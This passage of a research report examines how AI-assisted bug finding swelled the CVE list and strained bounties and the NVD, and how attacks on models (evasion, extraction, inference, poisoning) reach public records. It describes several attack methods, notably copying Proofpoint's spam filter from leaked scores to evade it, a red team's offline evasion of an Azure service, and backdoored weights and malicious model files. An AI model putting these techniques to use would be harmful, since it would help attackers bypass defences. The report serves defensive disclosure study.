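Both forecasts were too low. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, analyzed the 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and late October 2026. His tables imply that about 73,200 appeared from April 2026 onward, more than Gamblin forecast for the whole year. The monthly average rose from about 3,800 records before April 2026 to more than 10,000.

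The timing of GitHub's contribution as a CNA is less clear. Mosk matched about 10,900 of the records to advisories in GitHub repositories, which suggests that GitHub issued roughly 6% of the total over the whole period.

Microsoft's monthly security updates show the change more clearly. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in March, 167 in April, 200 in June, 400 in August and 966 in September. Microsoft started using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, around April. The timing is consistent with the model contributing to the rise, but the monthly totals do not show which flaws it found.

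The CVE list cannot settle that question either, because fewer than half of its records name a finder. Mosk added names from vendors' acknowledgments, open-source projects and other sources, and counted 41,299 credited finders, only 14 of which were AI systems. Researchers who use AI tools usually take the credit under their own names, so nobody can count AI discoveries from these credits.

### Bounties that stopped accepting reports

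On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Google had already tried a milder measure. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported in March that the program would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but in the statement it quotes, Google asks for better proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz. This Google service automatically tests open-source code by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Such proof suits a memory error in a file loader much better than a missing permission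 check, which doesn't cause a crash.

The Internet Bug Bounty also paused new reports because of AI-assisted research, SecurityWeek reported. Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw. It has not confirmed that AI reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, called the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", largely because different people were using the same tools to find the same flaws. Better proof would help Google reject false reports, but it would not stop many researchers from reporting the same real bug to the Linux project.

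Companies still pay people who find flaws. SecurityWeek reports that Google may pay less for individual flaws in its Chrome browser but expects to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

#### Whether the pause covers TensorFlow

The pause probably covers TensorFlow, which the Czech technology site Root.cz lists among the program's projects in its article *Google zastavil program odměn za nalezení chyb v open-source projektech*. Google's rules before the pause covered all public repositories in the GitHub organizations it owns, and gave path traversal and memory corruption in file parsers as examples of product vulnerabilities. Researchers have found both kinds of flaw in machine-learning software.

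According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, Google directs reports about open-source projects closely linked to its AI products to its AI bounty, and those linked to its cloud products to its cloud bounty. A TensorFlow flaw that also affected one of Google's AI services might therefore still earn a reward despite the suspension, but a crash that affects only people who run TensorFlow on their own machines probably would not. Keras's position is less clear because Root.cz lists only examples of covered projects, and Keras is not among them.

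Google's statement about pausing submissions exempts supply-chain reports and reports already submitted, although the TechRadar article that quotes it says Google paused all submissions. Google would still accept, for example, a report of a way to slip malicious code into an official TensorFlow package.

During the pause, Google can still assign a CVE identifier to a flaw it learns about in another way. But the pause removes a reward that, under Google's earlier rules, was up to $7,500 for a product flaw in a flagship project, or $3,133.70 in a standard one. Google paid nothing under those rules for flaws in low-priority projects, including code that accompanies its staff's research, so the pause changed little for people looking for bugs in that code.

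### The July forum and the argument over alarm

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's online forum on AI-enabled discovery, held on July 30, 2026. The forum notes (CVE Program, 2026) include a survey of participants, nearly half of whom received and validated reports as part of their work. Many described large increases in report volume, some tenfold or more. They also said that obvious nonsense was giving way to polished reports that could still be wrong. Such reports take longer to reject because readers can no longer judge them by their style.

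The survey, which its organizers called a beta test, probably overstates how typical these experiences are, because people with a backlog had more reason to attend. A minority of respondents had noticed no meaningful change, and others said AI saved them time when drafting records or reproducing bugs. Open-source maintainers tended to report little relief from automation.

Gamblin, who had moved to Empirical Security, titled his talk "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He argued that the CVE Program exists to give vulnerabilities names, so a longer list does not mean anyone is in more danger. Part of the growth comes from additional CNAs recording flaws that once went undocumented, and only a small fraction of records need urgent action. He wanted people to count attacks and repairs rather than records. Robert Hansen, of the company Rude Evidence, similarly said that the number of published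 vulnerabilities was increasing much faster than the number attackers used.

This is a good answer for an executive alarmed by a rising line on a chart, but it helps a volunteer maintainer less, because she has to read a report before she knows it is safe to ignore.

Gamblin's colleague Ben Edwards looked at whether AI had affected the number of records each CNA published. He saw signs of recent growth but warned against relying on anecdotes, because people still have to check and coordinate a finding before it becomes a record. Mosk's later count leaves little doubt about the growth itself.

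Daniel Larson of CISA described the difficulty of finding someone to take responsibility for each flaw. AI tools report flaws in abandoned projects and in components built into other products, where it may be unclear which CNA should act. CNAs of last resort may then have to decide with incomplete technical information, while the suppliers who could help them are overloaded with reports.

Participants also disagreed about how much AI can help with repairs. Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes from reviewers. TechRadar reports that researchers at 1Password tested AI-written patches and found that 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw. The figures measure different things, since a reviewer can approve a patch that would fail against a determined attacker. But they suggest that the number of patches produced is a poor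 measure of how many flaws were repaired.

### AI companies as CNAs

The CVE Program is testing whether the companies that build the most capable AI models should record the flaws they find in other people's software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the terms for an initial six months.

The pilot requires more evidence than the ordinary rules do. A participating company must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and identify the product by its repository or download. It must also give the type of weakness, which other CNAs may leave open until they can determine it. Identifying the type may be hard to automate. At the July forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that language models recognize vulnerable code more reliably than they choose the right CWE entry for it.

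The pilot's limits on scope protect suppliers' control over their own records. A company in the pilot may not assign an identifier if the supplier is a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible. In other cases, the company must tell the supplier that the supplier can choose any CNA. If no other CNA has published a record after 72 hours, the company can publish one itself.

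Suppose one of these companies finds a new flaw in ExampleServe, and the project's security policy does not name a CNA. The company writes to the maintainers on a Friday evening. It may assign an identifier and publish by Monday evening, even if the maintainers were away all weekend. Researchers commonly give vendors up to 90 days to prepare a fix, according to Mosk. The pilot requires the company to notify maintainers before publication and to minimize the time users are exposed without a fix. A careful company would therefore usually wait longer than the weekend, but the terms do not set a longer minimum.

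A company also must not assign an identifier if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in a setup that the supplier does not support or that has little real-world security relevance. Ray's missing authentication could be excluded for lack of support alone, even though attackers have used it.

The CVE Program recommends that participants look at products whose suppliers do not respond, and at areas where a bounty has ended. TensorFlow may now be one of those areas. Google is a CNA, however, so a participating company could report a TensorFlow flaw to Google but could not assign the CVE identifier itself.

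All of this concerns flaws that AI finds in code. A company can cite a model server's repository or a published weight file, but a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers has no repository or download to cite.

The CVE Program's terms for the pilot list no participants or results. After six months, the program will review the pilot's outcomes, risks, workload and value to people who use CVE records, and may then extend, change or end it.

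### What the NVD no longer adds

NIST had fallen behind well before the surge that followed Mythos. A backlog of unenriched records had been building up in the NVD since early 2024, and NIST said in its notice of April 15, 2026 that it had been unable to clear it. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but could not keep up with submissions.

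NIST limited new enrichment to priority records and moved every backlogged record that the NVD had published before March 1, 2026 to "Not Scheduled". It will consider those records under the new criteria when it has time. It will reanalyze a modified record only if it knows that the change materially affects the data NIST added. Anyone can request enrichment by email, but NIST promises only to schedule the work "as resources allow".

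NIST gives priority to software that the federal government uses, so a widely used framework such as PyTorch may still qualify, unlike a small project such as ExampleServe.

A record without enrichment may have no standardized product name, which makes it easy to miss. For example, if a hospital runs ExampleServe and its scanner looks for new vulnerabilities by standardized product name, the scanner will miss any record that lacks that name. An administrator can still find the record by searching for "ExampleServe", but only if she knows that the hospital uses it, and many products include a model server without advertising it.

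Searching by type of weakness has the same problem, because NIST may never add a type that the CNA left out. A search for CWE-1427 already misses EchoLeak and would also miss any prompt injection whose record has no type.

Even records for the largest vendors can take time to become searchable. Mosk looked at vulnerabilities published after early June 2026 in products from firms with access to Mythos. Only 71% of them had standardized product data in the NVD data downloaded on September 10, but 93% had it by October 28. A September search for AI products could therefore miss records that the same search would find in late October.

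At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat proposed wider use of package URLs, standard references that identify a software package and where it comes from. Package URLs would work well for TensorFlow or PyTorch, which people install as packages, but would do little for a hosted assistant.

### Testing whether AI favors flaws that a machine can confirm

Memory errors seem well suited to AI tools, because a tool can guess at a flaw, run the program and see whether it crashes or sets off an automatic memory checker. If this ease of checking determined what AI tools found, the CVE list would contain a growing share of memory errors and a shrinking share of flaws that require an understanding of what the software is supposed to do.

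Mosk tested this with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos from April 7, 2026. He studied 13 of these organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, NVIDIA and Anthropic itself. His main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. These firms also make operating systems, phones and network equipment, and they had other AI tools, so the study measures what access to Mythos added beyond those tools.

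For each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk counted the vulnerabilities published and estimated

log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β(Glasswing_i × Post_t) + ε_it

Here N_it is the number of vulnerabilities in firm i's products in month t. The term α_i absorbs lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and δ_t absorbs changes that affected every firm in the same month. The product Glasswing_i × Post_t equals 1 only from the month a firm gained access to Mythos. So β measures how much more disclosures grew for the Glasswing firms than for the Chinese firms. The error term ε_it is the remaining variation.

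Mosk's estimate of β for all vulnerabilities was 0.784, which corresponds to an increase of about 119%, or about 36 more vulnerabilities per firm each month. The table converts his estimates for each type in the same way. When he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

| Type of vulnerability | Monthly average per Glasswing firm before the launch | Estimated increase |
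|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 119% |
| Memory errors | 8.4 | 90% |
| Everything except memory errors | 20.0 | 116% |
| Flaws a machine can confirm | 12.9 | 128% |
| Complex weaknesses | 15.5 | 105% |
| High-impact flaws | 14.5 | 151% |

Flaws a machine can confirm include memory errors and flaws that a crafted input can demonstrate, such as SQL injection. Complex weaknesses include missing authorization checks, broken authentication and weak cryptography. Disclosures rose by an estimated 128% for machine-confirmable flaws and 105% for complex weaknesses. That difference is too small to be meaningful because the 95% confidence interval for complex weaknesses runs from about 32% to 220%. Mosk therefore found no sign that access to Mythos favored flaws that are easy to check.

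The raw totals are consistent with a modest shift towards memory errors. These made up 33.0% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities before the launch and 36.3% over the whole period from January 2024 to September 2026, so their share after the launch must have been above 36.3%. Mosk's regression can miss such a shift because it weights every firm equally, whereas a few very large firms can dominate the totals.

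The comparison group could also hide a shift toward memory errors among the Glasswing firms. If publicly available AI tools helped Chinese firms and the researchers who study their products find more memory errors, the regression would subtract that increase from the Glasswing firms' result. The table also covers every flaw the Glasswing firms disclosed, including those reported by outsiders without access to Mythos. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, but explained only about a third of the increase. The study is therefore better evidence about what entered the record after the launch than about what Mythos is good at finding.

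The estimated overall effect also depends on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase was about 40%, but this estimate was less certain. That comparison had to end in May 2026 because Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in June without naming them. The Glasswing firms account for about a sixth of the CVE records published since April, so most of the growth in the list came from other sources.

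Disclosed flaws may be a small part of what the model found. Anthropic said its partners had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still unpublished. If firms disclose the flaws that are easiest to fix first, the mix of vulnerability types could change as the rest appear.

Mosk's results on attacks give Gamblin some support. The Glasswing firms disclosed many more vulnerabilities, but the number that attackers exploited did not change measurably relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Because exploitation is so rare, the data cannot rule out a moderate rise, though they can rule out a doubling.

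Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Part of the drop may continue an earlier decline. If researchers really are shifting to other vendors' code, small suppliers could receive more reports just as other programs are cutting back on checking them.

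### An inference about model-level flaws

Mosk did not study model-level flaws, so his results can only suggest how AI discovery will affect them. Everyone who reproduces a crash sees the same thing, but confirming a model-level flaw takes judgment. An AI tool can easily alter an image so that a classifier changes its answer, but somebody still has to decide what the right answer was and whether the error matters. For a jailbreak, somebody has to judge whether the reply breaks the developer's policy, then repeat the test often enough to rule out chance. Another model can do some of this judging, but people then have to check how often it is wrong.

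AI tools will probably find these flaws even without an automatic test to confirm them. No automatic test can confirm a missing authorization check either, yet disclosures of complex weaknesses still doubled. Once someone reports a missing authorization check, though, the developer can usually agree on who should have had access and add a few lines of code. A supplier may not accept that a misread road sign or a jailbreak is a vulnerability at all, and faster discovery will not settle that dispute.

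AI tools will therefore probably add software flaws to the CVE list much faster than model-level flaws. The model-level share of the list could shrink even while researchers find more of these flaws than ever. CNAs may also become more reluctant to record model-level flaws as these flaws become easier to find, because a single tool can produce thousands of misleading images.

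## Evasion, extraction, inference and poisoning in the public record

CVE records have no field that marks a flaw as involving AI, so anyone counting such flaws must first classify the records. Totals range from a handful to several thousand, depending on the definition of an AI vulnerability. In every count, ordinary software flaws far outnumber attacks on what a model has learned.

### How many CVE records concern AI

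*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" (conventional flaws in the software that AI depends on) and "Adversarial AI" (direct threats to AI systems). Maugeri used an "actor-critic" system, in which one AI agent proposes a label and another checks it.

About 2,010 of the records (1.57%) concerned AI. Of these, about 1,340 (1.05% of all records) were supply-chain flaws, and about 670 (0.52%) had adversarial implications. The adversarial records mostly reflect efforts since 2024. Maugeri matched the adversarial records to the categories in NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and found some categories underrepresented. The taxonomy also includes prompt injection, so evasion, extraction, inference and poisoning together must account for fewer than 670 records, possibly far fewer.

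These figures are estimates, because even a small error rate can greatly distort the count of such a rare category. If the system wrongly labeled one in every 200 of the other records as adversarial, it would add about 640 false cases, nearly as many as the whole category. It could also miss real ones. In the record for the GitHub Copilot flaw, prompt injection appears only in the address of a linked article, so a system that uses the description would probably classify the flaw as an ordinary bug. Maugeri recommends adding the full text of advisories and the weakness types to the system's input, and using more advanced language models.

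*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* reports 6,086 AI-related records from 2018 to 2025. To find them, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, the AI business of the security company Trend Micro, filtered 330,239 records by keyword and had a language model check the matches. The total includes 3,127 records on graphics processors and other AI hardware, such as flaws in NVIDIA's drivers. People use these chips for gaming as well as for training models. Excluding the hardware category leaves 2,959 records.

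The two studies cover different years, so their rates are easier to compare than their totals. Girnus and colleagues classed 2.8% of all records from 2021 through 2024 as AI-related, nearly twice Maugeri's share. They counted about 119,000 records in those four years, so Maugeri's 128,000 probably include only the first few months of 2025, unless he left some records out.

Their yearly figures also show how much a count depends on who is looking for flaws. AI-related records rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, an increase that Girnus and colleagues call artificial and attribute to Google's audit of TensorFlow. But the count did not fall afterward, and it reached 2,130 in 2025.

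Jordan (2025), writing for the security company Fluency in *State of AI Vulnerability 2025*, counted four AI vulnerabilities in 2024 and 13 in part of 2025. He objects to counts that treat any flaw near an AI system as an AI vulnerability, and cites the API security company Wallarm, which reported more than 400 AI vulnerabilities for 2024. Girnus and colleagues found 1,583 for the same year, about 400 times as many as Jordan.

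Jordan's definition is narrower, but he does not apply it consistently. He says he included AI frameworks, yet his 2025 list omits the failure of PyTorch's restricted loader, CVE-2025-32434, and includes a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a program for tuning a computer's motherboard. All four records from 2024 and three of those from 2025 involve prompt injection. No record on either list describes evasion, extraction, inference or poisoning.

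Keyword searches lead to the same kind of mistake as the ASUS entry. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to large language models (LLMs), such as "openai" and "llama". They found 295 advisories and examined the 133 affected packages by hand. Thirty-five advisories (12%) concerned packages unrelated to LLMs, and another 34 concerned general tools that people often use with LLMs. The remaining 226 concerned packages designed for LLMs.

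Expel, a company that monitors customers' networks for attacks, selects records by vendor in *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*. It tracks more than 1,250 records from 50 AI vendors and found evidence of exploitation, broadly defined, for 4.2% of them.

| Count by | Period | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | 2018–2025 | 6,086 | Everything from graphics drivers to agents |
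| Maugeri | 2021–2025 | About 2,010 | Supply-chain flaws and adversarial AI |
| Expel | Up to 2026 | More than 1,250 | Records from 50 AI vendors |
| Shifat and colleagues | January 2025–January 2026 | 295 | GitHub advisories that mention language-model terms |
| Jordan | Part of 2025 | 13 | AI frameworks and their implementations, selected by hand |

A larger count does not necessarily include more model-level flaws. Girnus and colleagues put 876 records in a category called "AI model security", but it covers the software that serves and validates models. They also link 755 records on data pipelines to the risk of poisoning. A pipeline flaw may let an attacker tamper with training data, but the record describes the flaw, which can be reported even if nobody has poisoned any data.

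Shifat and colleagues show that the same advisories can look ordinary or specific to AI, depending on how they are classified. Their 295 advisories fall under 99 weakness types from the CWE list, mostly familiar ones such as code injection and unsafe deserialization, and they found no new type. They also labeled 100 advisories using the software security foundation OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications. Supply-chain risks appeared in 44%, excessive agency (too much freedom or permission to act) in 20%, and prompt injection in 18%. Two people labeled the advisories independently and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76.

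One of these advisories describes a flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing package, that let an attacker run code through a prompt template. GitHub correctly labels the flaw as code injection, but that label does not show that a prompt template was involved. A researcher who counts weakness types would miss the connection to AI unless they also read the advisory.

### How two researchers copied a spam filter

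One CVE record describes both extraction and evasion. In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied part of an email filter made by Proofpoint and used the copy to get past the original. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* lists both researchers at Silent Break Security.

The attack worked because Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into email headers. According to the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a forerunner of MITRE ATLAS, the researchers collected these scores and trained their own model to reproduce them. They searched for text that the copy scored favorably and used what they learned to write emails that the real filter also scored favorably.

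The copy made the search much easier because the researchers could query it as often as they liked without Proofpoint seeing anything. Testing a wording on the real filter means sending an email and waiting for its score, and thousands of test emails might attract attention.

#### Proofpoint's response

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that an outsider could obtain the scores by writing to an address that does not exist, because a mail server behind the filter may return the message with the score still in its header. Proofpoint recommended a setting that rejects mail to invalid addresses before it reaches that server. Customers could also stop the filter from adding the header, which Proofpoint said would not make the product less effective.

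Proofpoint also argued that the attack was less serious than the CVE description suggested. The copied engine, MLX, detects only spam, not viruses or other malware. Its score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block mail. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient.

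These objections are reasons to expect less damage, but they do not refute the finding. Proofpoint listed every version of Email Protection as affected, and in its severity assessment it marked the report as confirmed and the exploit as functional. The frequent updates would protect customers only if the updates changed the patterns the copy had learned, and Proofpoint did not say how much those patterns changed.

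#### What the record contains

MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* describes the copying and the evasion clearly in three sentences, but its fields for supplier, product, version and weakness type contain only "n/a". The description gives a date instead of a version, saying the issue affects the product "through 2019-09-08". Ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding*, an index page for the researchers' code, shows that they created their repository early on September 9 UTC, when it was still September 8 in the United States. The date therefore probably comes from the researchers' work, not from a change to the product. MITRE published the record more than six months later, on March 30, 2020.

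The severity score is 3.7 out of 10. It reflects a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leaked information but not the spam that gets through. To score the evasion as well, someone would have had to decide how much harm a misclassified email does, which depends on the email.

The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the weakness type as "Incorrect Comparison", which does not describe a copied model or a leaked score. AVID (2023) files the case only under "Adversarial Example", although its taxonomy also has a category for model theft. A person searching either database by category for stolen models would miss one of the few public cases.

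#### Why this case received an identifier

MITRE did not publish its reasons for assigning the identifier, but the case had three features that most attacks on models lack. It concerned one supplier's product, the researchers had published code that others could examine, and customers could stop the leak by changing a setting, as Proofpoint explained in its response.

The case also supports NVIDIA's view that the service around a model is at fault when it reveals too much in its answers. But hiding the scores would not stop someone who already had a good copy from searching it for favorable wordings until the real filter changed enough to make the copy useless.

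The same report might be less likely to receive a CVE today, because under the current CVE rules, getting past an imperfect detector should not usually count as a vulnerability. The researchers would do better to emphasize the exposed scores. Longpre and colleagues note that MITRE recognizes some machine-learning CVEs, but that existing disclosure practice has little precedent for many cases specific to machine learning. A single record from 2020 with most of its fields blank adds little precedent.

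### Evasion and extraction in the other channels

Evasion appears most often in databases of attacks. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MITRE ATLAS case studies, describes a test against a model that detects spyware from its network traffic. The testers removed parts of the traffic that the spyware did not need, and the model classified the rest as harmless with more than 80% confidence. AVID has an entry on bypassing malware detectors, according to Bieringer and colleagues.

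PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes another case, in which a red team, a group that attacks a system to test its defenses, obtained the target model and its data. The team prepared misleading inputs offline and confirmed through an exposed interface that these inputs fooled the live service. Having the model made this much easier than it would have been for an ordinary customer, who could only have guessed at inputs and checked the answers.

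These case studies help a defender understand how an attack unfolds but are less useful for checking a particular installation. An administrator would need to know which versions of the spyware detector the testers fooled and whether a later version resists the same change. CERT/CC's misclassification note is even less useful for this, because it covers a training method rather than a product.

Few bug bounties ask for evasion reports, and those that do seldom publish what they receive. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, bounties aimed specifically at AI had largely focused on fairness and algorithmic bias up to 2023.

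Extraction is harder to trace in the public record because an attacker can copy a model in two ways. Bieringer and colleagues distinguish between querying a model repeatedly to train an imitation and copying the model file byte by byte. They found that practitioners tend not to separate the two, because the company loses its model either way.

Whether an attacker exploits a software flaw or only sends ordinary requests largely determines whether a CVE identifier is assigned. If a path traversal flaw in ExampleServe let a visitor download the weights, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) would treat it like any other file leak. If a rival sent ExampleServe a million ordinary requests and trained a model on the answers, the server would be accepting requests it was supposed to accept. The operator could limit requests per customer, but someone would have to choose the limit, and the rival could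 open more accounts.

Companies may be more willing to describe such attacks anonymously, since competitors can then learn that copying happens but not whose service allowed it. Only one of the nine AI incident collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared used anonymous reports. It had 32 entries, and they cite it for cases in which attackers reverse engineered existing models.

### Training data that a model gives away

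No CVE record, vendor advisory or coordinator's note turned up for an inference attack against a named product. Records about leaks from AI assistants may look similar but concern different data. EchoLeak exposed documents that Copilot had retrieved while answering a question, and the GitLab flaw exposed a private issue in the same way. An inference attack reveals information about the model's training data, so removing the assistant's access to a mailbox would not help.

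Bieringer and colleagues cite research in which a particular string made a language model repeat sensitive training data. Such a finding is difficult to publish responsibly as a vulnerability report. If a clinic's model outputs a patient's file, the most convincing evidence is the file itself, and publishing it would expose the patient again. The clinic could confirm the leak privately, but an outsider usually has no training data to compare with the output.

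Proving that an attack reveals whether one person's record was in the training data is harder still. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the records of one in every 1,000 people in a city, and an attack is right 90% of the time, both for people whose records were used and for everyone else. A positive answer about a randomly chosen resident is then correct less than 1% of the time, because nearly all positive answers are about people whose records were not used. The attack can still reveal a lot about someone the attacker already suspects is a patient, so a useful report would need to state the error rates and whom the researcher tested.

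Bieringer and colleagues suggest that a researcher identify the cause of a leak and reproduce it on a public model, using data that is safe to share. Other developers could then test their own models without seeing the original data. But if the researcher has misidentified the cause, developers may fix the leak shown in the public model and leave the original one in place.

Some companies, including Microsoft, say they accept reports of inference attacks. Reports accepted under a bounty may never become public, so the lack of published cases does not show how often companies receive such reports.

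### Tampered models on public hubs

Poisoning leaves an obvious record when the model misbehaves in public. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people's messages on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to repeat offensive statements, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Anyone could see the result, but customers had no installed version to replace.

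Most reports of malicious models on public hubs concern code hidden in the model file, rather than evasion, extraction, inference or poisoning. Hugging Face checks uploaded files with commercial scanners and with Picklescan, which JFrog says Hugging Face built with Microsoft.

The security company ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face that Picklescan had not flagged, probably because their uploader had compressed them in an unusual format. CyberScoop reports that Picklescan relies on a list of dangerous functions, and a ReversingLabs researcher warned that such lists do not adapt well to new threats.

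The number of flagged models on a hub is a poor measure of attacks. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that many flagged models appeared to come from KREONET, a South Korean research network. Security researchers may have uploaded them as tests, so counting them as attacks could exaggerate the danger. A user who loaded one would still run a stranger's code.

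The word "backdoor" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. JFrog describes attackers inserting backdoors into pretrained models and links to its report on malicious pickle files, where the backdoor is code that runs on the user's computer. In the door camera that admits anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses, the backdoor is in the trained weights, which produce the wrong answer without needing a hidden program.

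A scanner can find the malicious code, but it has nothing comparable to look for in the door camera's weights. They are millions of numbers, and the harmful ones look like the rest. The owner could test the camera on 10,000 ordinary faces and see no problem, because none of those people would be wearing the glasses. Safetensors, a file format that JFrog's *Unveiling 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan* describes as safer than pickle, stores the numbers without any code that could run. This protects the owner's computer, but a backdoor in the weights would remain intact.

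A flaw in a hub can connect the two kinds of tampering. DeepLearning.AI's article describes how HiddenLayer found a way to impersonate the bot that converts models to Safetensors on Hugging Face. An attacker could have used this to send changes to other people's repositories and replace their models. Fixing the conversion service would remove the flaw, but anyone who had already downloaded a replaced model would still have the wrong weights.

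Databases of malicious packages are a better fit for the hidden code. Shifat and colleagues cite earlier research that identified thousands of malicious packages on PyPI, the main Python package registry, many with names similar to those of popular packages. An attacker could give a poisoned model a similarly misleading name. A reviewer can find password-stealing code by opening a malicious package, but would need to know what behavior to test for when examining the model file.

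The owner of a misbehaving model may not be able to prove that someone poisoned it. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the cause could be poor data, reused weights or a fault in the training code. Finding a suspicious example in the training data does not prove that it caused the behavior. The CVE rules allow a CNA to assign an identifier to a maliciously modified product only if it has reasonable evidence of the modification, and no record for poisoned weights was found.

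### Where each attack appears

The table shows where public examples turned up. "Regularly" means several separate cases, and "occasionally" means one or a few. "Not found" means no example turned up, though one may exist. The bounty column shows whether companies say they accept such reports, because payments and findings often stay private.

| Attack | CVE records | Vendor advisories | Bug bounties | Coordinators' notes | AVID and MITRE ATLAS |
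|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Occasionally: Proofpoint's spam filter | Occasionally: Proofpoint's response | Occasionally: Microsoft accepts altered inputs | Occasionally: CERT/CC's misclassification note | Regularly: the spyware detector |
| Extraction through answers | Occasionally: Proofpoint's spam filter | Occasionally: Proofpoint's response | Occasionally: Google accepts extraction reports | Not found | Occasionally: the copied spam filter |
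| Inference | Not found | Not found | Occasionally: Microsoft rates the reconstruction of training records | Not found | Not found |
| Poisoned data or weights | Not found | Not found | Occasionally: Microsoft rates poisoning during training | Not found | Occasionally: Tay |

Four of the positive cells depend on the Proofpoint case, and a fifth, for extraction in ATLAS, is the same case again.

Without it, the columns for CVE records and vendor advisories would be empty. The table excludes unsafe model files because they are software flaws, which often have CVE records and advisories.

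### Why so few cases reach the record

The CVE rule on imperfect detectors excludes much of the evasion research. Bieringer and colleagues would accept part of this exclusion, because they argue that virtually all models have potential vulnerabilities of the known kinds and that reports merely confirming this are not worth collecting. They would record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit and how.

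Waiting for attacks would delay some useful warnings, though. Proofpoint's customers could act on the research before any spammer had copied the filter.

Another argument for collecting fewer individual reports is practical. An attacker can choose from dozens or hundreds of methods for altering an input, and each successful query could count as a separate incident. A company that assigns engineers, lawyers and press officers to every security report could not do the same for every misleading image. Bieringer and colleagues propose "disclosure datasets", batches of harmful inputs that organizations would share for developers to use when they next strengthen their models.

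Other cases go unrecorded because nobody takes responsibility for them, even within one company. The security team may expect the AI team to handle an attack on a model, while the AI team expects the security team to do it. Finding the right people is hard even for ordinary bugs. At the CVE Program's July forum, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that identifying the correct product or engineering team becomes difficult as the number of findings grows.

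Bieringer and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of every reused model and dataset, so that a company can trace a problem to its source and warn others who used the same component. This would help most with poisoning. If the door camera's maker knew which weight file it had started from, it could compare its camera with others built on that file.

The lack of a fix affects disclosure more than eligibility for a CVE identifier. Participants at the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* discussed whether coordinated disclosure can work when an AI vulnerability is "unpatchable". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already asked what "patching" would mean for an AI system. It also asked whether people should presume such systems vulnerable until proven secure, which might make private disclosure unnecessary.

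Eight years later, the answer still depends on the attack. Bieringer and colleagues write that some defenses against evasion are reliable on smaller models, but defenses for larger ones are hard to evaluate and often lead to an arms race. Proofpoint, however, could tell customers how to stop the leak of scores without first making its model harder to fool. A researcher is more likely to produce a usable advisory by looking for a flaw that can be fixed by changing the service around the model.

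Secrecy prevents outsiders from making or checking other findings, because they can use only what the product reveals. Pearce and Landers succeeded because Proofpoint's filter revealed its scores. If it had only delivered or blocked each email, they would have learned much less from each attempt.

Bieringer and colleagues consider whether a company could share a substitute model that reproduces the attack, though such a model might itself leak training data. They also consider zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof might show that a model misclassified an input while keeping the weights secret, but the researchers say combining these proofs with AI is still in its infancy.

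The remaining cases appear only in research papers, whose authors have little reason to spend weeks finding out which products an attack affects. Of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared, three take direct submissions and five rely on papers, news reports and similar public sources. A database built from public sources will contain the attacks that researchers found interesting enough to publish but miss those that a company discovered and quietly dealt with.

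### Military classifiers that outsiders cannot test

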